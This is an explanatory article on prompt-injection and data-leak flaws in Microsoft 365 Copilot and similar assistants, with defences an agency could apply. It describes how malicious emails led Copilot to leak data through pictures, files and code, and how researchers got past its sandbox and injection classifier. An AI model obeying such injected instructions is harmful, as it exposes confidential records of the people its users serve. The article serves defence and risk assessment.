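| ReLeak (2026), three flaws | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Ask an ordinary question | Pictures, files Copilot had written, or code it ran | 8.6 for the code route |

In ShadowLeak, the request that carried the data came from the provider's side, so the user's browser and the employer's monitoring might have no record of it. When a provider says it knows of no exploitation, its customers, including agencies, often cannot verify this themselves.

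The SearchLeak link pointed to a real microsoft.com address, according to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*, so training staff to check where links lead would not have helped much.

On 3 December 2026 the team that found EchoLeak, now part of Cato Networks, published *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), which describes three separate ways an email could make Copilot leak data. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Microsoft's protections against prompt injection stopped none of them. Copilot had gained new abilities to show pictures, write files and run code, and data could leak through each of them. Copilot ran the code in an isolated environment that was supposed to have no network access, but the researchers got around that restriction.

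Cato reported the three flaws between 29 July and 20 August. Microsoft fixed the code flaw on 17 September and the other two on 11 and 15 November, so those two stayed open for at least 83 days after Cato reported them. Cato knows of no real attacks. Cato sells AI security products and benefits from alarming news, but Microsoft patched all three flaws and rated one critical, which is good evidence that they were serious.

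### Confidentiality labels that failed

Agencies can mark documents as confidential and set a policy that keeps marked documents out of Copilot. In early 2026 this policy failed without an attack, and Copilot Chat summarised emails in users' Drafts and Sent Items folders even when they were labelled confidential. Customers reported the problem on 21 January, and Microsoft's advisory of 3 February blamed a "code issue", according to Office 365 IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026). The problem did not seem to affect other folders, but if the caseworker wrote the family's letter as an email, it would have been in both affected folders, first Drafts and then Sent Items.

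A support dashboard for NHS workers in England carried the notice about the error and implied that the health service was affected, according to the BBC News report *Microsoft error sees confidential emails exposed to AI tool Copilot*. In late February, Microsoft had still not said how many organisations were affected, Freestone (2026) wrote in *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails*.

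The news site DIGIT reports that Microsoft said the error gave nobody access to information they weren't already authorised to see. That is probably right, since the emails were in the users' own folders. But an agency that excludes a letter from Copilot wants to keep it out of the prompt, where a flaw like EchoLeak could reach it. The ReLeak flaws may already have existed while the labels weren't working, though nobody has shown that anyone combined the two.

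Labels leave gaps even when they work. Microsoft's documentation, quoted in *Outlook Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential E-mails*, says that labelled content stays out of Copilot in certain Office apps but "remains available" to it in other scenarios. Staff also forget to label things. Microsoft plans a control that would keep sensitive files and emails out of answers from Copilot's Cowork feature even if nobody has labelled them, according to Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026). Microsoft expects to release the control in January 2027, and it will work only if software has already classified the file correctly.

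### Why nobody can promise to stop prompt injection

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) addressed the underlying weakness in December 2025 in David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, which compares it with an older attack on databases. Programs send commands to a database in a language called SQL, and careless programs used to paste whatever a visitor typed directly into a command. A visitor could therefore type SQL into a search box and make the database run it. Programmers solved this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command.

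Nobody has found an equivalent for language models. The developer's instructions, the caseworker's question, the family's letter and the stranger's email all reach the model as one sequence of tokens, and the model predicts the next token from the whole sequence. Developers can mark some of the text as data or train the model to prioritize certain instructions, but the marks are also tokens in that sequence. David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable. He calls language models "inherently confusable" and says that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for one.

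Filters still help, but they have to succeed every time. Suppose a filter stops 99% of malicious emails. If an attacker sends 300 emails, each worded differently, and the filter's errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

The chance of a leak is lower than this, because an email that gets through must still come up in a search and have a way to send data out. The 99% is also made up. Ravia explains how the team got past Microsoft's classifier but does not measure how often it fails, and a supplier that advertises a filter should be able to give that number. A useful measurement would come from testers who knew how the filter worked and could keep rewording their emails, as a real attacker would.

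David C warns buyers about any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection and prefers suppliers who explain how they reduce it. The same caution applies to the end of Ravia's article, which offers Aim Labs' own guardrails as protection for all assistants of this kind.

### Files that too many colleagues can open

An assistant can also expose the letter when everything works as intended. According to Microsoft, Copilot shows users only material they already have permission to view. In many organisations that is far more than anyone meant them to see, because of sites shared with the whole organisation, public links and group memberships that nobody has reviewed for years. John (2026) reports in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* that Microsoft calls this oversharing one of the most common risks when an organisation introduces Copilot.

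The video in the title shows an employee who asks Copilot for help with her goals and learns from a restructuring file that her job ends in February. Michael Bargury, the technology chief of the security company Zenity, told John that his company had seen many cases of AI agents revealing information to employees who shouldn't have had it. Bargury gave no figures, and Zenity sells software that monitors such agents, but his explanation is convincing. Permission systems relied partly on searching taking enough effort to put off most curious people, and an assistant now does the searching for them.

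A town hall might have 200,000 documents on a shared drive, including the caseworker's letter, which is in a folder that somebody opened to all staff by mistake. An employee who spent a minute on each document would need more than 400 working days to read them all. With an assistant, the same employee can type the family's surname and get a summary within seconds. The leak would be hard to spot because the access log would show an employee opening a file they had permission to open.

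Two-thirds of the security leaders in one survey had delayed or cancelled a Copilot rollout because it might expose confidential data (Palmer, 2026, *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns*). The survey came from CoreView, a vendor with an interest in the problem, so the exact share deserves some scepticism.

Delaying the rollout doesn't fix the permissions, and a colleague could already find the letter through ordinary search. A town can use the assistant to check for bad permissions before the rollout. Staff would create a test account with the rights of a new employee in, say, the parks department, then ask the assistant for salaries, disciplinary cases and the names of families with open files. If it returns any of these, a permission needs correcting. An empty answer doesn't prove that the permissions are right, because a different question might have turned up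 records.

### What software can enforce outside the model

David C recommends safeguards that don't depend on the model, so they still work when an injected instruction succeeds. Four would matter to the town, and each has a drawback.

The search software can refuse to fetch any file that the user doesn't have permission to open. This barely makes the assistant less useful, though someone has to correct old permissions. It does rule out the popular shortcut of a shared assistant that answers everyone from its own account with broad access. Permissions also limit what a malicious email can reach, but they don't stop the attack, because the injected instructions run with the rights of whoever asked the question. A department head's assistant can therefore leak more than a trainee's. Agencies would do well to give senior staff assistants that search fewer files. CISA did the opposite when it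 exempted its acting director from the ChatGPT block.

Willison (2025), a software developer who follows attacks like EchoLeak closely, observes that they need three things together: private data, text from an untrusted source and a route for sending data out. If the software removes that route, an injected instruction cannot get private data out, however many emails the attacker sends. The assistant could then not search the web, show pictures from outside, send messages or run code with network access. This would matter little to a caseworker who wants simpler wording, but it would make the assistant useless to someone who wants it to book appointments with a school.

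EchoLeak shows that it is hard to block every route by which data can leave a large product, because the data left through features that few people would think of as sending anything. An agency that hosts the assistant itself can block outgoing connections at its own firewall and test the block, but a customer of a hosted service has to trust the provider's engineering. Even if no data could get out, an attacker could still corrupt an answer, for example by making the assistant omit a warning from a case summary.

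The town could keep untrusted text from the assistant by letting it read internal files but no mail from outside. This would make the assistant much less useful in family services, where much of the work is reading what parents, schools and doctors send. Staff also save outside emails and reports in case files, so the software would have to record where each document came from.

A more flexible version lowers the assistant's access rights as soon as it reads something from outside. In the form David C cites, the model's privileges drop to those of whoever wrote the text. After reading a stranger's email, the assistant could summarise it but not open the family's file. The proposal's author acknowledged that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents", as The Record reports. A town could reduce this limitation by using two assistants, one that can read incoming mail but not files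 and one that can read files but not mail. The caseworker would carry the relevant facts from one to the other, which is slow but keeps a person in control of what passes between them.

**Human approval.** Software can hold every outgoing message until an employee has seen the recipient and the full text and approved it. This guarantees that somebody clicked, but not that they read the message carefully. Approving forty messages a day at fifteen seconds each takes a caseworker only ten minutes, but few people read the fortieth message as carefully as the first. Approval should therefore cover few actions and show the details that matter, such as an address outside the agency. It also covers only what the developer has classified as an action. In EchoLeak, the data left in an automatic web request, so an approval step for emails would not have been triggered.

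David C also advises logging enough to spot suspicious activity, potentially including all of the model's inputs and outputs. These logs can reveal an attacker's early failed attempts. But logging everything also creates another copy of every letter the assistant has read, which the town has to protect and eventually delete.

### Agents with wider permissions

Many newer products are agents, which carry out tasks as well as answering questions. An agent might read incoming mail, update a case record, and write to the school. David C's rule is to estimate the danger by imagining that the attacker has direct access to every tool the agent can use. By that rule, a Copilot that can only read and answer puts confidentiality at risk. If an agent can also change records, an attacker could use it to alter the address on a benefit claim or delete a note about a child's safety.

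Attacks are also easier when an agent works unattended. EchoLeak needed an employee to ask a question that brought the malicious email into the prompt, but an agent that goes through the whole inbox every night would read it without anyone asking. If the agent can write to shared files, injected instructions could also end up in documents that colleagues' assistants read later. Software that treats every file on the agency's own drive as internal would then not recognise that the instructions came from outside.

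The town can limit this by giving each agent only the tools for one task. An agent that sorts incoming mail needs to read new messages and choose from a fixed list of folders. It doesn't need the case files, the web or the ability to send email, so a malicious message could at worst end up in the wrong folder. An agent that handles a family's case from start to finish would save far more time, but it would need private files, outside mail and a way to send messages, the combination Willison warns about.
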